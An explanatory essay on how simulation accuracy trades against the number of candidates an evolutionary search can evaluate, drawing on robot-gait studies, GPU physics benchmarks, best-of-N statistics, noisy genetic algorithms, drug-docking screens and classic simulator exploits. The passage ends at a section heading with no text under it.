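# Simulation fidelity, evaluation cost and the breadth of evolutionary search

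## What simulation fidelity is, and why accuracy costs evaluations

Simulation-based search is design by trial and error on a computer. A program proposes a candidate, such as the shape of a wing, the layout of a power plant or the gait of a walking robot. A second program, the simulator, calculates how the candidate would behave in the physical world and returns a score. The search program keeps the best-scoring candidates, makes slightly altered copies of them, scores the copies, and repeats until time or money runs out. Engineers use this method when they have no formula linking a design to its performance and building every candidate would cost too much.

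Many of these programs are evolutionary algorithms, which borrow their vocabulary from biology. *Speeding-up Evolutionary Algorithms to Solve Black-Box Optimization Problems* (Echevarrieta, Arza and Pérez, 2024) describes the usual form, in which the algorithm starts with a random set of candidates (the population), ranks them by score (their fitness), and builds the next population from the best. A random change to a candidate is a mutation, and each round is a generation. The algorithm needs a great many scores, but no information about why a candidate works.

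*Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) describes searches for gaits for a four-legged robot with eight motors. Each motor follows a sine wave, and two numbers between 0 and 1 define the whole gait. A gait's score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. An *evaluation* is one run of the simulator, or one physical test, that gives one candidate a score. The *evaluation budget* is the total computing time or money available for evaluations in one search. One of the paper's searches kept a population of 40 for 200 generations, or roughly 8,000 evaluations. On the physical robot, that would take about 22 hours of continuous walking, plus the time to return the robot to the start after each trial.

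They also tried searching in simulation and copying the best gait to the robot. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation. On the physical robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some of them hardly worked. The difference between a candidate's performance in simulation and in the physical world is the *reality gap*. Here it came mostly from the feet, because the simulator modeled slipping poorly and fast, unstable gaits magnified its small errors.

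### Fidelity, exploits and surprises

*Fidelity* means how closely a simulator's results match the real system, or the most accurate model available where nobody can test the real system. Tests on the robot suggest that the same simulator can be accurate for one group of gaits and badly wrong for another. Mouret and colleagues tested 5,500 gaits on the robot and as many in simulation, and drew a map of the scores from each. The simulated map has four main peaks and the physical one has a single important peak, but many gaits scored above 900 mm on both.

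Nothing keeps a search algorithm in the region where the simulator is accurate. *20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) describes simulated robots that "explode": the search favours behaviours that break the joints, because the break throws the main body forward at high speed and the score rewards speed. This is a *simulator exploit*, a behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. A *valid surprise* is an unexpected behaviour that still works under accurate simulation or in reality. An ugly shuffling gait would count as one if the search had produced it and it had then carried the physical robot 1,200 mm. Both are unfamiliar behaviours with high scores, so the score does not distinguish them.

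Scores can be wrong because of noise or bias, which need different remedies. *Noise* is random error that averages out over repeated evaluations, such as the small differences between one physical walk and the next. *Bias* is systematic error that repetition does not reduce, as when a simulator with the wrong friction returns the same wrong distance on every run. The usual check for bias is *re-scoring*, or evaluating the best candidates from a low-fidelity search again at higher fidelity.

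The last few terms concern how widely a search looks. *Breadth of search* is how many candidates a search tries and how different they are from one another. *Quality-diversity search* makes breadth an explicit goal: it looks for a collection of solutions that are both good and different from one another. The best-known algorithm of this type is *MAP-Elites*, which keeps the best solution found in each cell of a grid of behaviour types. As Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set it out, the user first chooses a score and a few features that distinguish candidates. For the walking robot the features could be its average height and the heading it ends on, cut into ranges so that they form a grid. The algorithm then works like this:

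1. Generate some random candidates, simulate them, and put each into the grid cell that matches its features. Where two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
3. Simulate the copy, and note its score and its cell.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the occupant. Go back to step 2.

The copy often lands in a different cell from its parent, so a mediocre candidate in one part of the grid can have an excellent descendant elsewhere. Mouret and Clune give this as one reason why the algorithm tends to beat separate searches for each cell. It is also why the algorithm needs so many evaluations, which Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, counts as its main drawback.

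### The argument for cheap simulators

This set-up leads to an argument against accurate simulation. More accurate simulations take more computation per evaluation, so a fixed computing budget covers fewer candidates and the search is narrower. A narrower search misses surprising behaviours, which are the ones a designer would not have tried. Engineers who make a simulation more accurate to avoid exploits may therefore lose more from missed discoveries than they would have lost to exploits. Echevarrieta and colleagues state part of this argument, that faster evaluations let a search explore more thoroughly in the same running time, provided that the loss of accuracy does not hide which candidates are good.

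Some of the surprising results from low-fidelity simulators were only simulator errors, such as robots that explode. Nothing useful is lost when a more accurate simulator rules these out. A search that uses half its candidates to refine such an error has less useful breadth than you would expect from its evaluation count.

The strength of the argument depends first on the *price ratio*, the number of cheap evaluations that cost as much as one accurate evaluation. In *Finding Efficient Trade-offs in Multi-Fidelity Response Surface Modeling*, van Rijn, Schmitt and colleagues (2022) write the budget constraint using the inverse of this ratio, φ, which is the cost of a cheap evaluation divided by the cost of an accurate one. The number of accurate evaluations plus φ times the number of cheap ones cannot exceed b, the budget measured in accurate evaluations.

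Suppose an accurate evaluation takes 100 times as much compute as a low-fidelity one, so that φ is 0.01. The compute for 8,000 low-fidelity evaluations is then enough for only 80 accurate ones. In MAP-Elites with a grid of 1,000 cells, one evaluation can fill at most one cell, so the accurate search must leave at least 920 cells empty however good its simulator is. If the ratio were 2, the accurate search would have 4,000 evaluations, and the objection would be much weaker.

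### Where the price comes from

Simulations of air, water or heat usually divide space into a grid of cells and update every cell in small time steps. Van Rijn and colleagues give airfoil simulation as the standard case of adjustable fidelity, in which a finer grid is more accurate but slower. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells. The common schemes that compute each step directly from the last also need shorter time steps, because they become unstable if the flow crosses more than about one cell per step. Half the spacing therefore requires twice as many steps, which multiplies the total computation by 8 × 2 = 16. Halving the spacing again brings it to 256 times the original. Where diffusion limits the time step, as in heat conduction, the step must shrink with the square of the spacing, so each halving multiplies the computation by 8 × 4 =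 32.

The accuracy gained by halving the spacing depends on the scheme. In a second-order scheme, the error falls to a quarter for 16 times the compute, so compute grows as the inverse square of the error. In a first-order scheme, the error only halves, so compute grows as the inverse fourth power of the error, and an error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much compute.

Simulations that rely on random sampling follow a similar rule. An average over n independent samples has a typical error proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many samples and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The solar-plant simulator described in *solar* (Andrés-Thió, Audet and colleagues, 2024), released as a test bed for optimizers, can repeat a run with different random numbers until the averaged outputs settle to three significant digits. For the best known design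 in one version of the problem, the researchers required only an even chance that the outputs had settled. The program spent almost 12 days on that one design before reaching its cap of 50,000 repeats.

Machines that touch things take longer to simulate. The equations of motion change every time a finger or foot touches or leaves a surface, and the simulator has to work out all the contact forces at once, usually by repeated approximation. Each extra round of approximation takes time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys the methods that robotics researchers use and cites a comparison that found each one compromises on accuracy, robustness or efficiency. Stopping the calculation early leaves a larger error in grasping, which involves many lasting contacts on a light object, than in walking, which involves a few contacts against heavy ground.

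Doubling the length of the time step also halves the computation. But the step is easy to get wrong, and evolved soft robots have exploited a rule of thumb for choosing it. Abuelsamen cites an older comparison of physics engines showing that an engine run with a time step too long to be stable in effect computes different physics, in which a grasp that should hold fails.

Smaller time steps do not remove every simulation error. The contact method in the robotics simulator Drake lets a sliding object glide slightly above the surface, and its developers concede that the effect does not vanish as the time step goes to zero. This error is a bias in the equations themselves, so refining the time step cannot remove it. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tried three physics engines for their evolutionary experiments. None gave a notable gain in accuracy and all produced reality gaps, so at that time the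 group had no much better simulator that it could practically use.

A very accurate simulation can be slower than the physical experiment, which Mouret and colleagues point out can happen with fluids. A simulator that needs a minute to reproduce a robot's ten-second walk is slower than the real robot, but many copies of it can still run at once, and it does not wear out motors.

### Measured prices in engineering and robotics

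One accurate evaluation can take minutes or days. Echevarrieta and colleagues collected three examples from engineering: about 5 minutes for one wing configuration of a high-speed civil aircraft, well over an hour for one photonic or micro-mechanical device, and 98 hours on average for one car-crash analysis. In a week, one machine could evaluate about 2,000 wings, fewer than 168 devices, or one car. One candidate a week is too few for an evolutionary search, so crash designers have to choose a faster model.

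The solar-plant simulator lets researchers measure this trade-off directly because it has a fidelity setting that runs from 0 to 1. Lower settings reduce the work inside the simulation, for instance by following fewer rays of light or checking the plant at fewer moments of the day. Andrés-Thió and colleagues found that running time falls roughly in proportion to the setting, so a run at 0.1 takes about a tenth as long as one at full fidelity. Running time rises much more slowly with fidelity here than under the sixteenfold rule for grids.

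Low fidelity settings reduce accuracy more in some versions of the problem than in others. In the versions that limit which designs are valid, one limit caps the power that the plant may use to run itself. In one version, low settings hardly affect the judgment of whether a design meets that cap. In another, the judgment is reliable only at 0.9 or above, where little of the saving remains. A further version has no limits and aims only to minimize one number, which low settings underestimated for the vast majority of designs. This makes designs look better than they are, and more samples at the same setting would not correct it.

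In robotics, how much the same extra physics slows a simulation can depend almost entirely on the software. In *LocoMuJoCo*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2026) simulated a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in two ways. The fuller version checks the robot's body parts for collisions with one another and with the floor, which makes 502 pairs of shapes. The reduced version checks only the feet against the floor, which makes 14 pairs. With a program called MJX, which examines every pair at every step, the fuller version ran at 7,574 steps a second and the reduced one at 71,557, about 9 times as fast. With MuJoCo Warp, a newer program that discards distant pairs first, the difference was under 5 percent. Greater accuracy therefore tends to slow evaluations, but a better algorithm can sometimes remove nearly all of the slowdown from a particular improvement in accuracy.

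### How far graphics processors have cut the price

Both of those programs run on graphics processors, chips that carry out thousands of similar calculations at once. These chips have sped up simulation more than anything else in recent years. In the fuller humanoid simulation, one ordinary processor running one copy of the robot computed 1,126 steps a second, while one consumer graphics card running 8,192 copies computed 377,642. Each step covers a fiftieth of a second of robot time, so the card simulates about two hours of movement every second. A ten-second walk takes 500 steps, so the ordinary processor can complete roughly two evaluations a second and the card about 750.

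The factor of 335 somewhat overstates the card's advantage. Eight processes on the same ordinary processor reached 8,296 steps a second, which narrows the advantage to a factor of about 45. With only one copy of the robot, the card runs 402 steps a second, slower than the processor. The card saves time for searches that can score thousands of candidates at once, which evolutionary algorithms can do if the population is large enough to fill the card.

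That comparison didn't require worse physics, since Al-Hafez and colleagues ran the same robot model with the same settings on both chips. But developers often simplify the physics to go faster still. The humanoid task in MuJoCo Playground, a popular library, uses three rounds of its contact calculation where the fuller simulation uses ten, and it considers five pairs of shapes. It reached about 728,000 steps a second on the same card, though the two tasks differ in other ways, so this doesn't cleanly measure the speedup from the simplifications. The library also allows eight contacts per robot by default, and a robot uses all eight just by standing up. If a search found a gait involving the knees, it would exceed that limit.

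Loose contact settings also let solid bodies sink into one another. Abuelsamen explains that in simulators with slightly soft contacts, the depth of the overlap depends on the chosen stiffness. Only two of the simulators in the survey have a paper that reports this depth. Simulator speeds are also hard to compare, because some developers time only the physics, while others include the learning algorithm or image rendering. Of 47 studies that named a simulator of this type, 19 did not state how many copies they ran.

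Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUSimBench*, avoided much of that confusion by running seven simulators on one machine and timing only the physics. They simulated two scenes, a stack of 27 small cubes falling to the ground and a robot arm moving at random. To measure accuracy, they ran a physical experiment in which a steel ball rolled down a ramp into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide, and recorded where the cubes lay five seconds after the start. The last column of the table gives the average distance between the simulated and real positions, after pairing simulated cubes with real ones as favourably as possible.

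| Simulator | Steps per second, falling cubes | Steps per second, robot arm | Distance from the real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 74,000 | 149,000 | 2.5 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 30 | 135,000 | 3.4 cm |
| MJX | 5,300 | 1.9 million | 4.0 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 166,000 | 3.5 million | 4.2 cm |
| Genesis | 22,000 | 11.1 million | 4.8 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 472,000 | 1.9 million | 5.4 cm |
| Madrona | 481,000 | not supported | 211.6 cm |

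Madrona was the fastest simulator on the cubes but by far the least accurate. Its simulated friction was too low, so the cubes slid for metres. Isaac Lab was almost as fast and its error was forty times smaller, so the table does not show a steady trade-off between speed and accuracy. Even the most accurate simulator was off by more than the width of a cube. These results come from one experiment on one graphics card, and a different scene might change the ranking.

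The same tests revealed a source of noise that older simulators mostly lacked. Zhang and colleagues ran identical copies of the ramp experiment and found that in some simulators the copies drifted apart, because the order of arithmetic on the chip varies and contacts amplify tiny rounding differences. Two copies in ManiSkill ended 4.8 cm apart on average, which is more than the simulator's error relative to the real experiment. MJX and Genesis gave identical results every time, so repeating runs cannot reduce their errors of 4 to 5 cm.

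The speed columns bear more directly on how much accuracy slows a simulation. Genesis ran about 500 times slower on the loose cubes than on the arm, and MJX about 350 times slower. Crowded scenes with many contacts need careful physics, and they are where the graphics processor's advantage shrinks most. *GS-Playground* (2026) reports an extreme example, a densely packed scene in which MuJoCo Warp fell to 1.71 frames a second while the paper's own simulator kept up 1,015 on an ordinary processor. Developers have an interest in finding scenes that favour their product, but the slowdown is consistent with the benchmark.

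*ComFree-Sim* (2026) addresses that bottleneck by replacing the joint calculation of all contact forces with a formula that handles each contact separately, which suits a graphics processor well. The speedup comes from a further approximation, so it makes contact faster to simulate but doesn't settle how much computation accurate contact requires.

None of these benchmarks tracks the computing cost of a fixed level of accuracy over the years, so they don't show how quickly accurate physics has become cheaper. The evidence suggests that costs have fallen unevenly. For a search that can fill a graphics card, rigid robots with few contacts have become tens of times cheaper to simulate at the same fidelity. Crowded contact has gained much less, and Zhang and colleagues did not test fluids or soft materials. In 2017 Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubted that any simulator would ever combine the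 speed evolution needs with enough accuracy to make the reality gap a minor problem. Simulators now have that speed for walking robots. If an accurate fluid model costs about what it did in 2017 while the rigid-body shortcut costs a few hundredths of what it did, the cost ratio between them has grown, which strengthens the case for the cheaper simulator.

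## What extra candidates are worth when each score is rough

If a rough simulation takes a hundredth of the compute of an accurate one, the same compute budget can evaluate a hundred times as many candidates, but the result does not become a hundred times better. The gain depends on how quickly the best candidate improves as the search widens and how reliably the rough scores identify that candidate.

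### The best of N rough scores

Suppose each candidate has a true value, which a perfect evaluation would return, and a cheap score from a low-fidelity simulator. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), in units of standard deviations from the average. They are also jointly normal with correlation r. If r is 1, the cheap score ranks the candidates perfectly, and if r is 0 it carries no information. The search draws N candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest cheap score. Its expected true value follows in three steps:

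1. Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's cheap score is then m(N) on average.
2. When two quantities are jointly normal, a candidate with cheap score s has an average true value of r × s. The rest of the score is error.
3. The winner's expected true value is therefore r × m(N).

The same calculation applies to an accurate search, with r = 1 and fewer candidates, n, so its winner is worth m(n). The rough search's winner is worth more when r is greater than m(n) ÷ m(N).

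The function m grows slowly. It is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the last. If a budget covers either 100 accurate evaluations or 10,000 rough ones, the rough search does better only if its correlation exceeds 2.51 ÷ 3.85, or about 0.65. If the choice is between 10 accurate evaluations and 1,000 rough ones, the break-even correlation is about 0.47. The table gives the break-even correlation for other combinations.

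| Price ratio | Budget covers 10 accurate evaluations | Budget covers 100 | Budget covers 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The rough simulator has to be nearly as good as the accurate one if it uses half the compute, but it can be quite poor if it uses a hundredth. If the rough score equals the true value plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.65 means the typical error is about 1.2 times as large as the typical difference between candidates. The search with the rough simulator still does as well as the search with the accurate one, which supports the argument for breadth. That argument is stronger for smaller budgets, because the first few extra candidates add the most.

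The same formula can also favour accuracy. Suppose a budget covers 10,000 evaluations at a correlation of 0.5, for an expected result of 0.5 × 3.85 = 1.93. A simulator with a correlation of 0.65 that runs 25 times slower covers only 400 candidates, but its expected result is also 0.65 × 2.97 = 1.93. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.65 is therefore worthwhile if it slows the simulator less than 25-fold, even if the search loses most of its candidates.

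When scores are rough, a wider search also leads to more disappointment, because the gap between the winner's score, m(N), and its true value, r × m(N), grows with N. With a correlation of 0.65, the best of 100 candidates scores 2.51 against a true value of 1.63, and the best of 10,000 scores 3.85 against a true value of 2.50. An engineer who judged the two searches by this gap would prefer the narrow one, although the wide one produced the better design.

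Real searches differ from this model in several ways. An evolutionary algorithm alters copies of earlier candidates, so 8,000 evaluations amount to fewer than 8,000 independent tries, but it also moves towards good regions that random draws would rarely reach. The model's bell curve has no upper limit, whereas a robot with eight motors has a top speed. A single correlation can also mislead, because a simulator may be more accurate for some candidates than for others, as the four-legged robot's was for different gaits. The result depends on how well the scores rank candidates in the region where the search ends up.

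### Many rough scores or a few careful ones

The trade can be tested cleanly when the error is random, because the same computing time can go either to more candidates or to more samples of each. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, tested it on genetic algorithms, which are evolutionary algorithms that also combine parts of two parents. Their task was image registration, or lining up one digital image with another. A candidate is one way of adjusting the first image, and its score is the mismatch that remains, so lower is better. Comparing every pixel gives the exact mismatch, while comparing a few random pixels gives a noisy estimate with much less computation.

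Their theoretical analysis shows that a search is sometimes more efficient with less accurate evaluations, and the image experiment gave further evidence. Suppose the algorithm can take 2,000 samples in each generation. It could create 1,000 candidates and take 2 samples of each, or create 25 candidates and take 80 samples of each.

Two samples give a very poor estimate of any one candidate's quality. The search can still work because many candidates share a feature, such as a small shift to the left, and selection acts on all of them together. If half the population has the feature, then half of the 2,000 samples come from candidates with it in either design. The search can therefore estimate the effect of a shared feature about as well with the larger population, which also contains many more combinations to choose from.

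The best-of-N model leaves out this sharing and is less favourable to rough scores. In that model, 1,000 candidates at 2 samples each beat 25 candidates at 80 samples each only if the noise variance of a single sample is less than about 3.7 times the variance of the true values. With noisier samples, the 25 candidates do better in a one-off draw.

Creating, storing and comparing candidates also takes time, however few samples each one gets. Without this overhead, 25 candidates at 80 samples take as long as 1,000 candidates at 2 samples. If the overhead per candidate equals the time for 10 samples, the 25 candidates take as long as 2,250 samples, which is enough time for only about 187 candidates at 2 samples. If it equals the time for 100 samples, the number falls to about 44. Overhead therefore moves the best split back towards fewer, better-measured candidates. In a simulator, the overhead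 is any work that takes as long at low fidelity as at high fidelity, such as loading the model. With a physical robot, it includes walking back to the start.

Fifteen years later, Yu, Goldberg and Sastry, in *Optimal Sampling and Speed-Up for Genetic Algorithms on the Sampled OneMax Problem*, cast doubt on how general the gain is. In OneMax, a standard toy problem, a candidate is a string of ones and zeros and its score is the number of ones. The algorithm gets a rough score by counting the ones in a random sample of the digits and scaling up. Yu and colleagues fixed the quality of the final answer, rather than the computing per generation, and calculated how many digits the algorithm must read in total to reach that quality.

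Scoring a string of 100 digits by reading one digit instead of all of them takes a hundredth of the computation. But the scores are noisy, so under one standard rule for setting the population, the algorithm needs about ten times as many candidates for about ten times as many generations, and the total computation differs by 1 percent. A more cautious rule makes the population grow with the variance of the scores, and the rough scores then take about ten times as much computation overall as exact ones.

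Rough scores saved time only when the researchers set the population in advance at a larger size than the problem needed, and Yu and colleagues call this saving an apparent speed-up. In that case, the best number of samples per candidate equals the overhead time per candidate divided by the time one sample takes. With 500 candidates and an overhead equal to the time needed to read 20 digits, reading about 20 digits of each string was fastest, and averages over 50 runs matched the prediction.

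These results may be compatible with the image experiment. A population can be too small to contain a good solution, however carefully the algorithm measures each candidate. Extra candidates would then help a lot until the population reaches the size the problem needs, and much less after that. OneMax is also an easy problem in which every digit counts equally and nothing unexpected can turn up, so it gives little indication of how much breadth helps a search for unexpected solutions.

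### Bias and rare exploits

The sampling argument applies to noise but not to bias. Pooling samples across similar candidates works only because their errors are independent. If a simulator underestimates slipping, every fast gait shares the error, so a larger population gives the wrong answer more consistently.

Bias in a simulator is harmless if it adds the same amount to every score, because the ranking stays the same. It does damage when it favours one family of candidates over another. *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation* (Bhattacharya, 2013), a review of searches that use approximate models, warns that an evolutionary algorithm is very likely to converge on a false optimum, a peak that exists only in the approximation. The review concludes that most such searches also need some true evaluations.

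The bell-curve model does not account for such peaks, because very large errors almost never occur in it. Exploits can instead be modeled as rare events. Suppose, using an invented frequency, that one candidate in 10,000 is a simulator exploit. The chance that a search of N independent candidates includes at least one is then 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N, or about 1 percent for 100 candidates and 63 percent for 10,000.

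The same formula governs valid surprises. If they are also one in 10,000, an accurate search of 100 candidates has a 1 percent chance of containing one, and a cheap search of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance. The cheap search then ends in one of four ways:

- It contains both a valid surprise and an exploit (40 percent).
- It contains a valid surprise and no exploit (23 percent).
- It contains an exploit and no valid surprise (23 percent).
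- It contains neither (14 percent).

Suppose the engineer builds the highest-scoring candidate, and that surprises and exploits both outscore ordinary candidates and are equally likely to come top. The rough search then produces a valid surprise 43 percent of the time and an exploit 43 percent of the time, while the accurate search almost never produces either. Whether the rough search is better depends on how much a failed prototype costs. If the engineer can tell surprises from exploits before building, for instance by re-scoring a few finalists, most of that cost disappears and the chance of a valid surprise rises towards 63 percent.

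Widening the search multiplies the numbers of exploits and valid surprises by the same factor, so it doesn't improve their ratio. If one candidate in 100 were an exploit and one in 10,000 a valid surprise, 10,000 candidates would contain about a hundred exploits and one surprise. Someone might have to check all the exploits to find the surprise. The value of breadth depends on the resources each check takes and on how many checks the budget allows.

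Unlike the illustration, evolution does not draw candidates independently. Once a search finds an exploit, it breeds from it, and the descendants can take over the population. The search does the same with a valid surprise if it scores higher. Exploits also tend to lie close together, in the regions where the simulator is wrong, so a search can find none for a long time and then hundreds. The illustration also treats its accurate simulator as perfect, which no real simulator is.

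### A test with billions of molecules

Drug discovery provides a test on a very large scale. Molecular docking programs fit a digital model of a molecule into a pocket on the surface of a protein, trying many positions and shapes, and give the fit a rough score. Chemists then make a few of the high scorers and evaluate them accurately in the laboratory. The number of molecules available to researchers from suppliers' make-on-demand catalogues rose from 3.5 million in 2016 to over 29 billion. The basic version of this search scores every molecule and involves no evolution, so it resembles the best-of-N model more closely than a search for robot gaits does.

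Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, which took one or two seconds of computing per molecule. They drew random subsets of each library, from 100,000 molecules up to about a billion, and compared the 5,000 best scores in each. Above a million molecules, every tenfold increase in library size improved these scores by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

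A better docking score is useful only if it goes with better binding. For two of the proteins, earlier experiments had tested this on about 500 molecules from across the range of scores. The share that bound rose with the score to a plateau. As the library grew, more molecules and more distinct molecular frameworks scored well enough to reach that plateau.

The score of the single best molecule in each library departed from the steady trend, improving faster and faster. When Lyu and colleagues examined these winners, they found molecules that scored well because of errors in the scoring method. Some fitted the pocket only in a strained shape, while others had the wrong electric charges or a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. These artefacts, as the researchers call them, are the chemical equivalent of simulator exploits. In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor protein,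 over 98 percent of the top 100 had a misplaced hydrogen. Such errors almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

Lyu and colleagues explain the effect with an example. Suppose 0.001 percent of molecules are exploits, these all rank at the top, and the chemists can test only 100 molecules. A library of a million contains 10 exploits, which take up 10 percent of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which take up all of them. In simulations with other rates and distributions, exploits also came to dominate the top of the ranking as the library grew.

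The growth in exploits is harmful because the number of laboratory tests stays fixed. In a billion-molecule screen, hundreds of thousands of molecules can reach the plateau, so plausible candidates far outnumber the 10,000 exploits in the example, but the exploits rank above them. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest testing 20 molecules from each of five ranges of rank, from the top 100 down to the top million. In their simulations of the larger libraries, this cut the share of exploits among the tested molecules from 100 percent to between 25 and 50 percent. It takes no extra computing, and testing lower-ranked molecules sacrifices little because molecules on the plateau have roughly equal chances of binding.

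Correcting the scoring errors one at a time is harder, because the exploits are too rare to show up in small preliminary screens and differ from protein to protein. Lyu and colleagues also distinguish these exploits from the much more common molecules whose scores are somewhat too high. Spreading the picks doesn't help with those milder errors, which correspond to an imperfect correlation in the best-of-N model.

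Laboratory results suggest that the extra breadth was worthwhile. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares two screens against the same bacterial enzyme, AmpC β-lactamase. One docked 99 million molecules and led to 44 laboratory tests, and the other docked 1.7 billion and led to 1,521 tests. The larger screen had twice the hit rate and found fifty times as many inhibitors, though most of the difference in inhibitors comes from the extra tests. A commentary, *Virtual screening. Validated*, gives the hit rates as 22.4 percent for the larger screen and 11.4 percent for the smaller. It also reports a fairer comparison of 44 molecules that the researchers picked from each screen, in which 47.7 percent of those from the larger library were hits. The smaller screen found only five inhibitors, so its hit rate is uncertain. In the larger screen, hit rates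 stabilized only after several hundred tests.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares a library of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million and reports that the larger one had about 200 times as many high scorers, along with more potent molecules. The researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library and acknowledge that this was too few.

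Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, went back to AmpC with a library of 13.2 billion molecules. They report a hit rate of 37 percent for that library, compared with 25 percent for 1.7 billion molecules and 2 percent for 99 million. These rates don't match those in the earlier comparison because they use a different definition of a hit. Of 187 high scorers taken from each of the two larger libraries, 27 from the 13.2 billion were strong inhibitors (below 13 micromolar), compared with 11 from the 1.7 billion.

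Mailhot and colleagues achieved that gain with 241 tests spread over roughly the top one in 250,000 molecules, not just the very top of the list. In their experience, hit rates peak at about the top one in 100,000, and exploits start to appear within the top one in a million, which is 13,200 molecules in a library of 13.2 billion. The first few hundred molecules all fall in that range. The team also restricted docking to negatively charged molecules, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. In the earlier screen, most of the few top scorers without a negative charge had been exploits.

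All these comparisons are between a large library and a smaller one scored in much the same way, so they measure the value of breadth at a fixed fidelity. None of them tests whether the same money would be better spent on scoring fewer molecules more accurately. Later experiments on robots and genetic circuits make that kind of comparison.

More accurate calculations did help to identify the exploits. Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025), who reviewed ten successful screens of very large libraries, call efficient processing of the hit lists an "absolute necessity". *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) describes a direct test on AmpC. The researchers re-scored high-ranking molecules with independent methods, reasoning that a molecule that benefits from an error in one method is unlikely to benefit from the same error in another. Chemists then made and tested 128 molecules, including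 39 that the re-scoring had flagged as likely exploits. None of the 39 detectably inhibited the enzyme, while 57 percent of the other 89 did. With only 39 tested, the true share of inhibitors among flagged molecules could still be as high as about 7 percent, so the filter discarded few good molecules, if any.

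## Surprising behaviours from cheap simulators: which were errors and which were real

Chemists can check a surprising molecule by testing whether it binds. People who evolve robots and virtual creatures have mostly passed their surprises around as stories. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. The journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020. It sorts the anecdotes into four groups:

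- **Misspecified fitness functions:** the score rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted.
- **Unintended debugging:** the search found and used a bug in the software or hardware.
- **Exceeded expectations:** the solution was legitimate, and cleverer or stranger than the researcher had thought possible.
- **Convergence with biology:** the result resembled something in nature, such as parasites among self-copying programs.

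These groups are based on how each result surprised the researcher. An engineer choosing a simulator needs to know whether a more accurate one would have removed the behaviour, kept it, or run too slowly for the search to reach it. This question does not apply to most cases in the biology group, because they come from artificial worlds that do not model a physical system.

### Errors that better physics removes

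In 1994, Karl Sims published work on virtual creatures that evolved to walk, swim and jump. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network driving the joints. Some of the early swimmers moved through the water at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts.

The simulator used the Euler method, the simplest way to calculate motion in steps. The method treats the current speed and force as constant until the next step. That is nearly true for slow movement, but in a fast twitch the force soon reverses, and the method keeps applying the old force for too long.

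A weight on a frictionless spring shows how large the error can be. The weight's energy should stay constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by 1 + (ωh)², where ω is the weight's angular frequency (2π times the number of swings per second) and h is the length of a time step. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains a hundredth of a percent per step, which is easy to miss. With the same time step, a weight that swings ten times as fast gains 1 percent per step and doubles its energy in 70 steps. The error in Sims's creatures followed the same pattern. It was small for ordinary movement and large for rapid twitching, and the search favoured twitching because the extra energy raised the score.

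Halving the time step would halve the rate at which the spring gains energy, but it would also double the computation. If the program instead updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the position, the energy fluctuates slightly but doesn't build up, provided the steps are short compared with a swing. This takes no more computation than the original method, so removing an exploit does not always require a slower simulator.

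Sims also bred jumpers that knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. Correcting this programming mistake need not slow the simulation. After Sims fixed these errors, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the simulated physics.

The soft robots of Nick Cheney and colleagues exploited something more awkward, a rule that existed to save computation. Each robot was a collection of soft cells. As Lehman and colleagues explain it, the exploit worked like this:

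1. The simulator estimated each robot's stability from its number of cells. It used short time steps for robots with many cells and longer, cheaper steps for robots with few.
2. The search produced robots with only a few cells, and these got the longest steps.
3. During one long step, the bottom cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for contact.
4. At the next check, the simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the cells upwards. The robot had done no work to earn this push.
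5. The robot sank and rose again and again, and the vibration carried it swiftly across the ground.

Suppose a cell hits the ground at one metre per second. It sinks 1 mm before the simulator can respond if the time step is one millisecond, and 10 mm if the step is ten milliseconds. If the simulator treats the overlap as a compressed spring, ten times the depth stores a hundred times the energy.

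In Cheney's simulator, the fidelity of each evaluation depended on the candidate's design, so the search could lower the fidelity by changing the design. Any simulator that adjusts its accuracy to each candidate has the same weakness. The rule for choosing the time step may also have saved little computation on the small robots. If the computation per step is proportional to the number of cells, a robot with 5 cells could use the same fine steps as one with 100 and still finish 20 times sooner. Cheney's team raised the robots' minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and adjusted the rule. Despite its low fidelity, the same system also produced plausible gaits that resemble an inchworm's crawl and a horse's gallop.

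### Goals that accurate physics does not correct

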